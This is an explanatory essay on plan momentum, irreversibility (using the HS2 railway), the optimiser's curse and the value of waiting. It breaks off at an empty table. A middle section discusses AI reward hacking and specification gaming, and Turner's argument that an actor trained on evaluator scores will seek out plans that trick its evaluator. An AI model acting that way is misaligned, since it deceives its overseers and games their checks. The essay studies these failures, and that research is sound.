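# Momentum and irreversibility in the plans of capable optimisers

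## What does it mean for a plan to gain momentum?

A plan gains momentum when continuing it looks increasingly attractive compared with stopping. This advantage may be real, because most of the resources the plan needs have already been spent, or the people in charge may only imagine it. "Momentum" is a descriptive word here, not an established term in decision theory, but economists and decision theorists have studied parts of the idea under names such as sunk cost, irreversible investment and lock-in. The historian Thomas Hughes used "technological momentum" to describe how large technical systems become harder to steer as they mature.

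An *optimiser* is an agent or process that searches among options and picks the one it rates highest. A ministry comparing railway schemes is an optimiser, and so is an AI agent comparing ways to carry out a task. Either can adopt a plan that looks close to the best available, commit substantial resources to it, and discover its flaws after the plan has become hard to reverse.

High Speed Two (HS2), the railway that Britain is building between London and Birmingham, is an example with published figures. British officials judge such schemes by a benefit–cost ratio, which is the value of the benefits divided by the cost, so a scheme with a ratio below 1 costs more than it returns. When the government gave notice to proceed in 2020, the ratio was 1.2. By May 2026 the estimated cost had roughly doubled, leaving inflation aside, and the opening of the full line had slipped by between three and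 13 years. Yet *High Speed Two reset* (2026), a study by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, gives a higher ratio for completing the railway, between 1.5 and 6.4. At the present costs, the ratio in 2020 would have been 0.3 to 0.4. Official figures therefore support the government in finishing a railway that the same costs would have ruled out at the start.

### The terms

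A *plan* is a sequence of steps that an agent intends to take towards some end. Its *estimated value* is the score that an *evaluator* (a person, model or procedure) gives it in advance. Its *true value* is what carrying it out would deliver. The two can differ because of poor data. They can also differ because of choosing the plan with the highest estimate, since the highest of many estimates tends to be an overestimate, an effect known as the optimiser's curse.

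A *commitment* is anything that makes a later change of plan less likely: a settled intention, money spent, or a binding device such as a contract with a penalty for withdrawal. A *sunk cost* is resources already spent that no later choice can recover. An *irreversible step* is an action after which the agent cannot restore its earlier options, or can do so only by spending a lot relative to what is at stake. Sunk costs and irreversible steps often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A mining firm that pays for a geological survey cannot recover the fee, but it still has every option it had before the survey. Publishing a secret can be an irreversible step with no sunk cost.

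Formal models usually treat irreversibility as all or nothing. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost–benefit analysis, models a forest that a country can either preserve or irreversibly convert to farmland, but notes that in practice there are "many gradations of irreversibility". A cleared forest may grow back into one that looks much the same but has a different ecology. (Quasi-option value is the value of what an agent will learn later, given that it has not yet taken the irreversible step.) Perrings and Brock (2009), in *Irreversibility in Economics*, distinguish three strands of economic work on the subject: the opportunities that an irreversible investment forgoes, systems with several equilibria, and lock-in. In all three, the decision whether to stop involves how much it would take to get the earlier options back, and how close the recovered options would be to the originals.

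Mark Wild, chief executive of HS2 Ltd, the public company building the HS2 railway, has tried to estimate what it would cost to reverse the project. *HS2 cancellation cost advice* (Wild, 2026), his letter to the Department for Transport, which funds the line, explains that current law would require the company to demolish what it had built and return the land to its earlier condition. The company would have to take down viaducts designed to last 120 years and fill in bored tunnels, which in some places would cost more than building them had. Wild did not fully cost this. He estimated that a lesser restoration, which would leave the sites safe and stable with capped tunnels and landscaping, would cost £33 billion to £58 billion. Completing the railway would cost a further £46.8 billion to £61.7 billion. Parliament could relax the duty to demolish, but the structures left standing would still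 need upkeep. How irreversible a plan is therefore depends partly on what one is willing to count as reversing it.

### A worked example

Suppose a plan costs 100, in five equal stages of 20, and is expected to yield 120 when finished. A partly finished plan is worth nothing. The agent starts, expecting to gain 20, but then learns that the finished plan will yield only 75. Whether it should continue depends on how many stages it has completed by then.

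| Stages finished when the news arrives | Already spent | Left to spend | Net gain from here if it finishes | Overall result if it finishes | Overall result if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | −25 | −25 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 80 | −5 | −25 | −20 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | +15 | −25 | −40 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | +35 | −25 | −60 |
| 4 | 80 | 20 | +55 | −25 | −80 |

If the news arrives after one stage, the agent would be paying 80 more to receive 75, so it should stop and accept a loss of 20. If the news arrives after two stages, it would be paying 60 more to receive 75, so it should finish. The plan as a whole then loses 25, and nobody who knew the facts would start it from scratch, but stopping would lose 40. Getting the news one stage later therefore reverses the right decision. The agent needs no bias to carry on. It does so because it ignores the 40 it has already spent, as the standard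 advice on sunk costs recommends, and considers only what lies ahead.

Let *C* be the total cost, *V* the revised payoff and *s* the amount already spent. Finishing is worthwhile when *V* > *C* − *s*, or equivalently when *s* > *C* − *V*. The agent therefore passes the tipping point once its spending exceeds the plan's overall shortfall, *C* − *V*, which is 25 here. A mildly bad plan becomes worth finishing soon after it starts, and the larger the shortfall, the later this happens. If the news had cut the payoff to 10, the agent should have stopped even after four stages.

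Stopping a real project usually leaves the agent with some gain or loss, so the general rule needs one more term. An agent should continue when the expected remaining benefit exceeds the remaining cost plus the net value of stopping. That value may include resale proceeds or the profit from putting the freed resources to better use. It may also be negative, because stopping can bring expenses of its own, and this counts in favour of continuing. If abandoning the plan after one stage obliged the agent to spend 10 on clearing the site, the right-hand side of the comparison would drop from 80 to 70, and the agent should finish the plan after all. Any clearing bill above 5 would be enough to change the decision.

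That last term, the cost of cancelling, strongly influenced the HS2 decision. The remaining cost did not fall steadily as it does in the table. In May 2026 the Department for Transport's *HS2 6-monthly report to Parliament* (2026) estimated that the project would take about as many more years to finish as had been expected when construction began in 2020, with about as much money still to spend as had already been spent. Officials had put the cost of cancelling at around £11 billion in 2023, and it has more than quadrupled since, according to the National Audit Office. Part of the rise comes from new data and assumptions, and part from construction, since each new structure adds to the work of cancelling and reduces the work left to complete.

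Officials deduct the avoided cost of cancellation from the cost of finishing before they compute the ratio. At the midpoints of Wild's two ranges, finishing would cost £54.3 billion and cancelling £45.5 billion, which leaves a net cost of under £9 billion to set against the benefits of an entire railway. This subtraction is rough and ignores discounting, but it shows how a ratio can improve while a project gets worse. The result depends heavily on the cancellation estimate, which comes from the company that would lose the work and can't be benchmarked against any comparable project. The estimate includes an uplift of 66% for optimism bias, the habit of underestimating costs. Planners normally add such an uplift to make themselves cautious about starting a project, but when applied to the cost of stopping, it favours carrying on. Wild still considers the estimate conservative and thinks cancellation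 might well cost more. The National Audit Office did not audit the calculations.

In 2024, The Independent reported that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee saw "many uncertainties" in the government's earlier case for completing the line rather than cancelling it. The committee also found that the total costs of this part of the railway significantly outweighed its benefits, and its report *Delivering HS2 and Euston* (2026) repeats that finding. The finding bears on whether the railway was a good idea, but it does not contradict the decision to continue, which depends on the remaining cost.

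The Department for Transport's *High Speed 2 (HS2) Phase 1* (2026), which summarises the official assessment, gives a benefit-cost ratio that probably exceeds 1.5 for continuing, but only 0.3 to 0.4 as seen from 2020. There was already a smaller gap before the notice to proceed. In the department's *High Speed 2 (HS2) Phase One accounting officer assessments*, which cover 2019, the ratio was 1.4 on the cost still to come and 1.2 when officials treated no costs as sunk. The methods differ somewhat between the years, but the widening gap between the forward-looking and whole-project ratios is about as close as one can get to measuring momentum.

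### Three sources of momentum

A plan can also gain momentum because its remaining costs change, as in the example. If finishing comes to cost less, or stopping comes to cost more, continuing becomes the better choice, so an unbiased agent should take this kind of momentum into account.

In biased persistence, by contrast, the agent continues when it should stop under the rule, perhaps because it wants to justify its earlier decision or because it counts the money already spent as a reason to spend more. In the table, this is the agent that hears the news after one stage and still pays 80 for 75. Psychologists call this pattern escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course of action because of earlier investment in it, and have studied it in experiments since the 1970s.

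Momentum can also come from the way people select or build a plan. A sponsor who fears later reviews can sign long contracts early, or start work on every site at once. The same result can occur without anyone intending it. If an evaluator rewards plans for being likely to finish, plans that are hard to interrupt will score well. Something similar happened with the HS2 railway. According to *What went wrong on HS2*, from Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers, politicians wanted to keep up momentum in the early years, so the schedule drove key decisions and the project moved forward before its design was mature. This is evidence of haste, but it does not show that anyone set out to make the railway impossible to cancel. Early building would tend to have that effect whatever the motive.

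One way to tell these sources apart is to imagine handing the half-finished plan to a newcomer who has spent nothing on it and has no reputation at stake. If the newcomer would finish it, changed costs are enough to explain why the original agent carries on. If the newcomer would stop but the original agent won't, a likely explanation is bias or a private interest, such as a job that depends on the project. The test doesn't detect plans that someone deliberately made hard to stop, because the newcomer inherits the contracts and termination penalties and is right to take them seriously. Detecting those plans requires checking whether a comparable plan that was cheaper to exit was available at the time of the original choice.

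### Collingridge's dilemma

In the worked example, the news could have come at any stage, but with new technologies there is a reason for it to come late. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out this reason in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can easily change it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

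Collingridge's own example was the car. As Croy (1996) retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people in 1908 could still have changed the design and use of cars without much trouble, but they had no way to foresee air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Those harms are now plain, but cars have become hard to change. Widespread use reveals a technology's consequences but also entrenches it, because other technologies come to depend on it and would have to change too. Similarly, the agent in the five-stage plan learns the plan's consequences by committing resources to the later stages.

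Some technologies become entrenched more easily than others. Genus and Stirling list Collingridge's warning signs as long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure, all of which apply to a high-speed railway. Collingridge also described a loop in energy planning called the "hedging circle". Planners build generously for forecast demand, consumers adjust to the extra supply, and the growth in demand then appears to confirm the forecast. An agent in such a loop may never receive evidence against its plan.

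Collingridge thought early prediction hopeless, so he focused on making decisions easier to correct. He called a decision *corrigible* when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake does little damage and is cheap to undo. He recommended keeping several options open and preferring low fixed costs where the cost of correction is unknown. Research on AI alignment uses the same word for an agent that does not resist correction or shutdown by those responsible for it.

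Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, as Collingridge admitted, and that deciding how much to spend on it requires a rough prediction of how frequent and severe mistakes will be, but Collingridge had ruled predictions out. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes. Every decision also opens some options as it closes others, so an instruction to maximise the number of options is no help until the planner knows which ones are worth having. Croy would settle for some of the alternatives under development being corrigible. The objection defeats any rule that flexibility is always worth the money. It is weaker against the warning signs, because a planner can see that a project has a 20-year lead time and no resale value without forecasting what will go wrong.

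The record since 1980 is also evidence against the strongest form of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews some forty years of experience and finds that industrial democracies have brought many technological risks under control, often late and despite resistance from groups that had acquired a stake in the technology. One reason is that new machines often do harm through familiar flows of material and energy, which regulators can understand before the machines are widespread. Another is that some industries, such as civil aviation, build precaution into their equipment and routines from the start. More commonly, regulation has lagged and then caught up, as it did with polluting cars. The article counts that pattern as success only where the environment can withstand the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible damage.

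## Why does the best-looking plan tend to disappoint?

In the worked example, an agent expected 120 from a plan that cost 100, then learned that the plan would yield only 75. Bad luck or an analyst with a stake in the project can cause such a shortfall. But even without either, the agent should expect some shortfall because of the optimiser's curse, which Smith and Winkler (2006) named in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

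Suppose that every estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its errors average zero. An agent that picked a plan at random would have no reason to expect disappointment, but one that picked the plan with the highest estimate would. A plan can rank first either because it is good or because its estimate has a large positive error, and the estimates alone don't show which. In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options are all truly worth zero, and their estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so on average the agent expects 0.85 from an option worth zero.

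Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short general proof. Call the plan with the highest estimate the winner, and the plan with the highest true value the best plan. Then:

winner's estimate − winner's true value
≥ winner's estimate − best plan's true value
≥ best plan's estimate − best plan's true value

The first inequality holds because no plan has a higher true value than the best plan, and the second because no plan has a higher estimate than the winner. The last line averages zero because the best plan's estimate is unbiased. The winner's expected overestimate therefore cannot be negative, and it is positive whenever errors sometimes put the wrong plan on top. The proof holds even if the errors are not normal or independent.

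The curse affects the estimate more than the choice. In a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman explains that a naive estimate of how the optimiser's decisions will turn out is too optimistic, even though the decisions themselves aren't bad. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the plan with the highest one is still the best bet. The inflated estimate causes trouble when the agent uses it for something else, such as deciding whether to start at all or how much to borrow.

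Suppose the 120 in the worked example was the highest of ten estimates, the ten plans were equally good, and the estimates had a standard deviation of 15. The expected overestimate for ten options is 1.54 standard deviations, or about 23, so the plan should yield about 97. That is less than its cost of 100, so the agent should not start. But if the agent finds this out after one stage, the remaining cost is only 80, and it should finish. The optimiser's curse tends to produce mildly bad plans like this one.

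### Searching more widely

The overestimate grows with the number of options. Smith and Winkler calculated it for up to ten options of equal true value. The figures for 100 and 1,000 below come from the formula that Ben-Haim gives for the expected maximum.

| Options compared | Expected overestimate, in standard deviations of the estimates |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
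| 1,000 | 3.24 |

To derive the formula, let *F*(*x*) be the probability that one estimate falls below *x*, and *f*(*x*) the corresponding density. The highest of *n* independent estimates falls below *x* only if all of them do, which has probability *F*(*x*)ⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the highest estimate, *n* *F*(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ *f*(*x*), and the expected maximum is the integral of *x* times that density. The expected maximum rises slowly with *n*, so searching 1,000 options instead of 10 only roughly doubles the overestimate.

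Searching widely can still be worthwhile, because a wider search also finds better plans when plans differ in true value. Suppose true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The best-looking of ten plans then has an average estimate of about 2.2 and an average true value of about 1.1. For the best-looking of 1,000 plans, the averages are about 4.6 and 2.3. The wider search roughly doubles both the true value of the chosen plan and the amount by which the agent overestimates it, so a budget or deadline based on the estimate will also be further off.

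Options of equal true value are the worst case, because even perfect estimates could not separate them. Smith and Winkler also considered three options whose true values are evenly spaced. An error in their simulation made the published overestimates for this case too low, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Overestimate as published | Corrected overestimate | Chance of picking the best option |
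|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The curse shrinks much more slowly in the corrected figures than in the original ones, where it almost disappears once the options are clearly different. With a gap of two standard deviations, the agent picks the right option 92% of the time but still overestimates the winner by a fifth of a standard deviation. Ben-Haim's notes reproduce the uncorrected page, so anyone relying on a secondary account should check which figures it uses.

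Selection inflates the chosen option's estimate less when the options share the same errors. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the agent picks an option with a high estimate. If the errors always match, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the overestimate averages zero. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for developing one oil field, which all depend on the same guess about how much oil is there. Comparing such plans creates little optimiser's curse, though a bad guess about the oil would still make all of them fail.

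*A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) examines when the bias arises. It treats each candidate's running total of scores as a random walk, with the agent choosing the highest total at the end. The first fraction α of the observations generates a fraction √α of the total bias, so luck in the first quarter of the evidence produces half of it. One defence is to score the winner again on evidence that played no part in the choice. This is easy when comparing software on test data, but much harder when comparing railways, because the best new evidence often comes from starting to build.

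### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate sceptically, by combining it with what the agent would have believed about the plan beforehand. This prior belief has a mean, the value of a typical plan of that kind, and a variance, which measures how much such plans differ. When both the prior and the errors are normal, the corrected estimate is:

prior mean + *w* × (estimate − prior mean), where *w* = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

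Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls each estimate towards the prior mean. A precise estimate has a weight *w* close to one and barely moves, while a noisy estimate moves a long way.

Suppose plans of a certain kind are worth 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. Plan A has an estimate of 130 with an error standard deviation of 20, and plan B has an estimate of 115 with an error standard deviation of 5. For A, the weight on the estimate is 100 / (100 + 400) = 0.2, so the corrected estimate is 100 + 0.2 × 30 = 106. For B, the weight is 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8, so the corrected estimate is 100 + 0.8 × 15 = 112. The agent should choose B, even though A's original estimate was 15 higher. If the two estimates had been equally reliable, shrinkage would have lowered both without changing their order.

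The correction removes the curse because the corrected figure is the plan's expected true value, given everything the agent has observed. The agent chooses using those same observations, so the choice adds no reason to expect disappointment.

But the calculation is only as good as its inputs, and Ben-Haim raises the practical objection that it is unclear where the agent would get these distributions. If it believes A's error standard deviation is 10 when it is really 20, A's weight rises to 0.5 and its corrected estimate to 115, which beats B. A mistaken prior has the same effect. An agent that thinks plans of this kind are worth 120 on average estimates A at 122 and B at 116. In both cases the agent follows the procedure correctly and still picks the overrated plan, perhaps with more confidence than if it had made no correction.

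A partial answer is to estimate the prior from the options themselves, using the distribution of a large group of comparable estimates. Gelman notes that Smith and Winkler, as well as a 2007 paper of his own, use this approach, known as hierarchical Bayesian analysis. A highways department that has costed 50 bypasses could do this, but HS2 Ltd had no comparable project against which to benchmark its cancellation estimate. A wide search is especially likely to turn up unprecedented plans, for which a prior is hardest to find.

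### When errors have heavy tails

The formula above removes the same share of an estimate's excess over the prior mean, however extreme the estimate is. This is right when errors are normally distributed, because very large errors are then extremely rare, but it can be badly wrong when errors have a *heavy tail*. A heavy tail means that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

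The table below compares two cases. In both, the true values are normally distributed with mean zero and variance one, and the errors have variance three. In the heavy-tailed case, the errors follow a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Plan's estimate | Expected true value with normal errors | Expected true value with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
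| 5 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 25.00 | 0.04 |

With heavy-tailed errors, a plan with an estimate of 10 is a worse bet than a plan with an estimate of 3, because an estimate of 10 is more likely to come from an ordinary plan with a freak error than from an excellent plan. An agent that knew its errors were heavy-tailed could choose the lower-scoring plan. If it assumed its errors were normally distributed, it would choose the higher-scoring plan and expect six times as much as it should.

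Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this result. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their model, a plan's score is its true value plus an independent error, and the agent accepts only plans that score above some threshold. If the error has a heavy enough tail compared with the true value, then as the threshold rises, the expected true value of the accepted plans falls back to the average of all plans, so extremely strong selection is no better than choosing at random. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and true values have no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit. The optimiser's curse still applies, but the agent gains from searching harder.

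The paper mainly concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training language models. Developers first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. Developers hope that staying close to the original model will limit the reward model's mistakes.

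Kwa and colleagues show that this safeguard fails when rewards are heavy-tailed. Suppose training makes answers with a reward above some very high level *t* appear with probability *c*/*t*. These answers add about *c* to the average reward. As *t* rises, they become so rare that the KL penalty for including them shrinks towards zero. Since *c* can be arbitrarily large, a model can reach an enormous average reward while remaining almost identical to the original. If true value has a light tail, the average answer is then hardly any better than before.

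This proof shows what could happen, but Kwa and colleagues found little sign of it in their own tests. They used two open reward models to score 30,000 random strings and 16,000 strings from a chat model. Most of the reward distributions looked roughly normal, although one was ambiguous. They also searched directly for strings with extreme rewards. A policy that used the best such string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 but raise the reward by less than 0.03. However, the models were small, and the search covered a tiny part of the space of possible strings. Limiting the reward to a fixed range would prevent the catastrophic case, but could cause other mistakes. For example, a trading agent whose rewards were limited this way would have no reason to care about the size of a very large loss.

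Light-tailed errors do not guarantee a good result if the errors depend on true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values follow a standard normal distribution and the errors are unbiased and light-tailed at every level of true value. Plans with a true value between −1 and 1 have noisy estimates, while the estimates of all other plans are exact. Very high scores come almost entirely from the mediocre plans, because a mediocre plan with a large error is much more common than an outstanding plan. Kwa and colleagues state that the expected true value tends to 0 as selection gets stronger. Working through their distributions gives 1, the top of the mediocre range, but in either case searching harder eventually stops producing gains. The rewards they measured looked light-tailed, but they think some kind of dependence between error and true value probably explains why true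 performance fell under heavy optimisation in earlier experiments with reward models.

Selection can also do harm when the measure's error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it damages the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of the goal and constructs an example of the strong form. In the example, the expected value of the goal falls to zero, the lowest value the goal can take, as the measure rises. The highest-scoring options are then the worst available, whereas with independent errors they would have been average. The same paper finds a "benign" version when goal and error are jointly normal. The measure loses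 its correlation with the goal among the very highest scorers, but the goal keeps increasing.

The result an optimiser should expect from a hard search therefore depends on its rarest, most extreme errors, about which it has the least data. It may be able to estimate the size of its typical error well from a thousand ordinary plans and still learn nothing about the one-in-a-million error that a stronger search would find.

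### Plans that fool the evaluator

In all these models the errors exist before the search starts, and the agent runs into them by accident. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the problem is much worse when the agent is aiming for high evaluations themselves. He considered a design in which an actor proposes plans and an evaluator scores them, say by how many diamonds each seems likely to produce. If training works as intended, the actor aims for high scores rather than diamonds. A plan that tricks the evaluator into giving a very high score serves that aim better than one that produces a fair number of real diamonds. So the actor will deliberately search for plans that trick the evaluator, and a more capable actor will be better at finding them.

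Turner illustrated the difference with a mother who wants her son to do well at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. The second goal gives the boy a reason to study his mother's blind spots. The first does not, even though he still considers several plans and picks the one that seems best. Turner therefore objects to building an agent whose final goal is the evaluation, not to planning or to using scores during training. He thought it about 95% likely that nobody would train an evaluator able to withstand an actor of comparable intelligence, and he recommended giving up on designs that need one.

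Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that strong selection for the wrong thing leads to bad outcomes, but he didn't agree that the alternative avoids them. Someone has to instil the right values in the agent, and that process can go wrong too. If a trainer mistakes a picture of diamonds for real ones and rewards the agent for it, the agent may end up valuing pictures of diamonds, and it will pursue them just as effectively as Turner's actor pursues high scores. The schoolboy might come to value difficult work for its own sake and enrol in harder and harder courses while his grades collapse. Shah thought Turner had compared a realistically flawed evaluator with successfully instilled values.

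Turner replied that values can tolerate flaws that evaluators can't. Two people obsessed with diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white, would both make diamonds. The flaw in their values, if it is one, doesn't get worse, because neither is looking for ways to exploit it. But if an actor searches all possible plans for the one its evaluator scores highest, a single plan that the evaluator hugely overrates is enough to ruin the outcome.

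Shah replied that an evaluator only has to be good enough that this particular actor can't exploit its errors. It could have access to the reasoning behind a plan, or even to the actor's whole training history, as well as the finished proposal. He also doubted that an agent with values of its own would avoid the problem. An agent that values diamonds and wants to produce them more efficiently will come across processes that leave impurities, and will have to decide how impure a diamond can be. Its search for efficiency pushes it towards errors in its concept of a diamond, much as the actor is pushed towards errors in the evaluator. Turner maintained that this agent would want to avoid such errors, whereas the actor would seek them out. He accepted that an agent with values could deceive itself, as people do in motivated reasoning, for instance by presenting a plan that serves one of its motives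 as though it served another.

The disagreement is over whether small mistakes in an agent's values grow under optimisation as badly as small mistakes in an evaluator. Neither Turner nor Shah had experiments to settle it. Shah's objections don't refute Turner's narrower point that once the actor is looking for the evaluator's errors, their distribution depends on how hard it looks, so a shrinkage formula fitted to past plans no longer applies. They do weaken Turner's recommendation, because giving an agent good values also requires somebody to evaluate its behaviour during training. The evaluator may also be a person the actor can persuade, which creates further problems at each stage of a plan.

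### Quantilisation

Another response is to limit how strongly the agent selects for estimated value. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment non-profit, proposed a method in 2015. The agent starts with a distribution of actions that the designers trust, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. It ranks these actions by estimated value, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one at random, weighted by its probability in the trusted distribution. With *q* = 0.1, it picks from the top 10%. With *q* = 1, it imitates the trusted distribution, and as *q* approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary maximiser restricted to actions that the distribution contains.

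The attraction of quantilisation is a limit on hidden costs, meaning harms that the agent's estimates leave out. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the trusted distribution, *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantiliser, and *c*(*a*) its hidden cost, which is never negative. Then:

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*) / *q* for every action *a*
so Σ *Q*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *D*(*a*) *c*(*a*)

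The first line holds because the quantiliser discards everything outside the top fraction and scales up the rest by 1/*q*, so that the probabilities add up to one. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, also proves it for an action that straddles the cut-off. Multiplying the first line by each action's cost and summing over the actions gives the second. An agent with *q* = 0.1 therefore has an expected hidden cost of at most ten times that of the trusted distribution, and one with *q* = 0.01 at most 100 times. The agent doesn't need to know what the hidden costs are, or how its errors are distributed. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the method, Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same limit on costs does better.

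Quantilisation also reduces the optimiser's curse. If a thousand options are all worth zero and their estimates are normal with a standard deviation of one, the maximiser's expected overestimate is 3.24, while that of a quantiliser with *q* = 0.1 is about 1.75. The quantiliser's figure hardly changes with a million options. Taking the best of *N* random draws from the trusted distribution limits expected harm in a similar way, since no action can become more than *N* times as likely as it was under that distribution, but the limit loosens with every extra draw.

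However, the agent gives up most of the value that a harder search would find. It can never choose an action that the trusted distribution excludes, however good, and it usually passes over the best action that remains. Lowering *q* recovers some of that value but weakens the guarantee faster. Suppose that estimates under the trusted distribution are normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and that its actions have an average hidden harm of 0.05. At *q* = 0.1, the average estimate is about 1.75 and the hidden harm is at most 0.5, so the agent can count on an expected value of at least 1.25. At *q* = 0.01, the average estimate rises to about 2.67, but the hidden harm could be as high as 5, and the agent might do much worse than if it had imitated.

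The guarantee also weakens over a series of decisions. An agent that quantilises at each of ten steps with *q* = 0.5 could make a particular sequence of actions 2¹⁰ (1,024) times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. Quantilising once over whole plans avoids this, but it requires a trusted distribution over them. The choice of distribution matters even more when harm is irreversible. If one in 10,000 trusted plans ends in disaster, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 could choose such a plan as often as one time in 100.

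Carey found that the guarantee also depends on the unmeasured part of an action's value having a ceiling, so that an action may be much worse than its estimate but not unboundedly better. If the unmeasured part has a floor instead, either maximising or imitating gives a better guarantee. If it has neither, only imitation gives any guarantee.

He also tested the method on three simple video-game tasks in which the agent's measured reward differed from the real aim. In one, a car had to reach a finishing line but earned reward for moving to the right, and the reward-maximising agent stayed on the right-hand hill. In another, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and the maximiser leaned forward and fell over. The third was a pinball game in which the maximiser scored by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilisers, trained on between 380 and 3,835 recorded human games,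 did better than the maximisers on the real aim in all three tasks. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 was also clearly better than plain imitation at hopping, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball.

Nobody has yet shown how to apply the method to large AI systems. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one of the people behind a related proposal for risk-averse AI said that how to train a quantiliser is an open problem. Imitating recorded games was enough for Carey's tasks, but to get plans better than any a person has made, designers would need a distribution that includes such plans and that they still have reason to trust.

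## When is it better to wait before an irreversible step?

An agent may do better to wait before taking a step it cannot undo if useful information is on the way, even when going ahead has a positive expected value. Economists call this the *irreversibility effect*. It applies even to an agent that has corrected its estimates for the optimiser's curse, so it is a separate reason for caution.

The result goes back to two papers from 1974. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can lower its net benefit and so justify restricting it. Claude Henry reached the same conclusion about irreversible investments and named this the "irreversibility effect".

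Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, sets out the basic case. The owner of some wild land can develop it now or later, but can never restore it once it is developed. The owner knows what development would earn, but not how valuable the wild land will be later. The owner is *risk neutral*, caring only about the average outcome, so the case for waiting does not depend on a dislike of risk.

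### A two-period example

Suppose an agent can deploy a new system now or wait one period, and cannot withdraw the system once it is deployed. Deploying now yields 10 in the first period. In the second period, the system yields 50 with probability 0.6 or loses 60 with probability 0.4. Ignoring discounting, deploying now is worth 10 + 30 − 24 = 16 on average. Under the usual *net present value* rule, an agent should go ahead with any project whose expected benefits exceed its expected costs, so this agent should deploy now.

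Now suppose an agent that waits will learn, before the second period, which outcome it would get. It gives up the 10 and deploys only if the outcome would be good, so it expects 0.6 × 50 = 30, nearly twice what it expects from deploying now.

Waiting is better here only if the step is irreversible and the agent will learn something that could change its decision. If the agent could withdraw the system after bad news, deploying now would be worth 10 + 30 = 40, and waiting would be a mistake. If no news were coming, an agent that waited would face the same gamble a period later, worth only 6. And if the bad outcome were a gain of 5 instead of a loss of 60, the agent would deploy whatever it learned, so it would lose 10 by waiting.

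Graham-Tomasi's version of the rule shows what the agent has to weigh. When the gamble is favourable on average, as it is here, the agent should act now only if:

first-period gain > discount factor × probability of regret × loss if it regrets acting

In the example, the left side is 10 and the right side is 1 × 0.4 × 60 = 24, so the agent should wait. Graham-Tomasi treats the right side as a shadow tax. An agent that ignored the chance to learn would still choose correctly if it had to pay 24 to deploy in the first period.

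The rule does not depend on the value of the good outcome. If the agent raises its estimate of that value from 50 to 100, deploying now is worth 46 and waiting is worth 60, so waiting is still better by 14. A more valuable outcome is therefore no reason to hurry, provided it will still be available next period. This matters for an agent that searches widely, because the plans it finds will tend to have good outcomes with high estimated values.

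### Two measures of the value of waiting

Economists have two ways of measuring what waiting is worth. In this example, the quasi-option value, which comes from the work of Arrow, Fisher, Henry and Michael Hanemann, is 24, and the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularised in the 1990s is 14. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that the quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that the agent has waited, while the option value is the net value of waiting, given that the agent will learn.

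The working-paper version, *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013), derives both from three ways of valuing the decision to wait. Deploying now is worth 16 in every case.

| What the agent takes into account | Value of holding back now |
|---|---|
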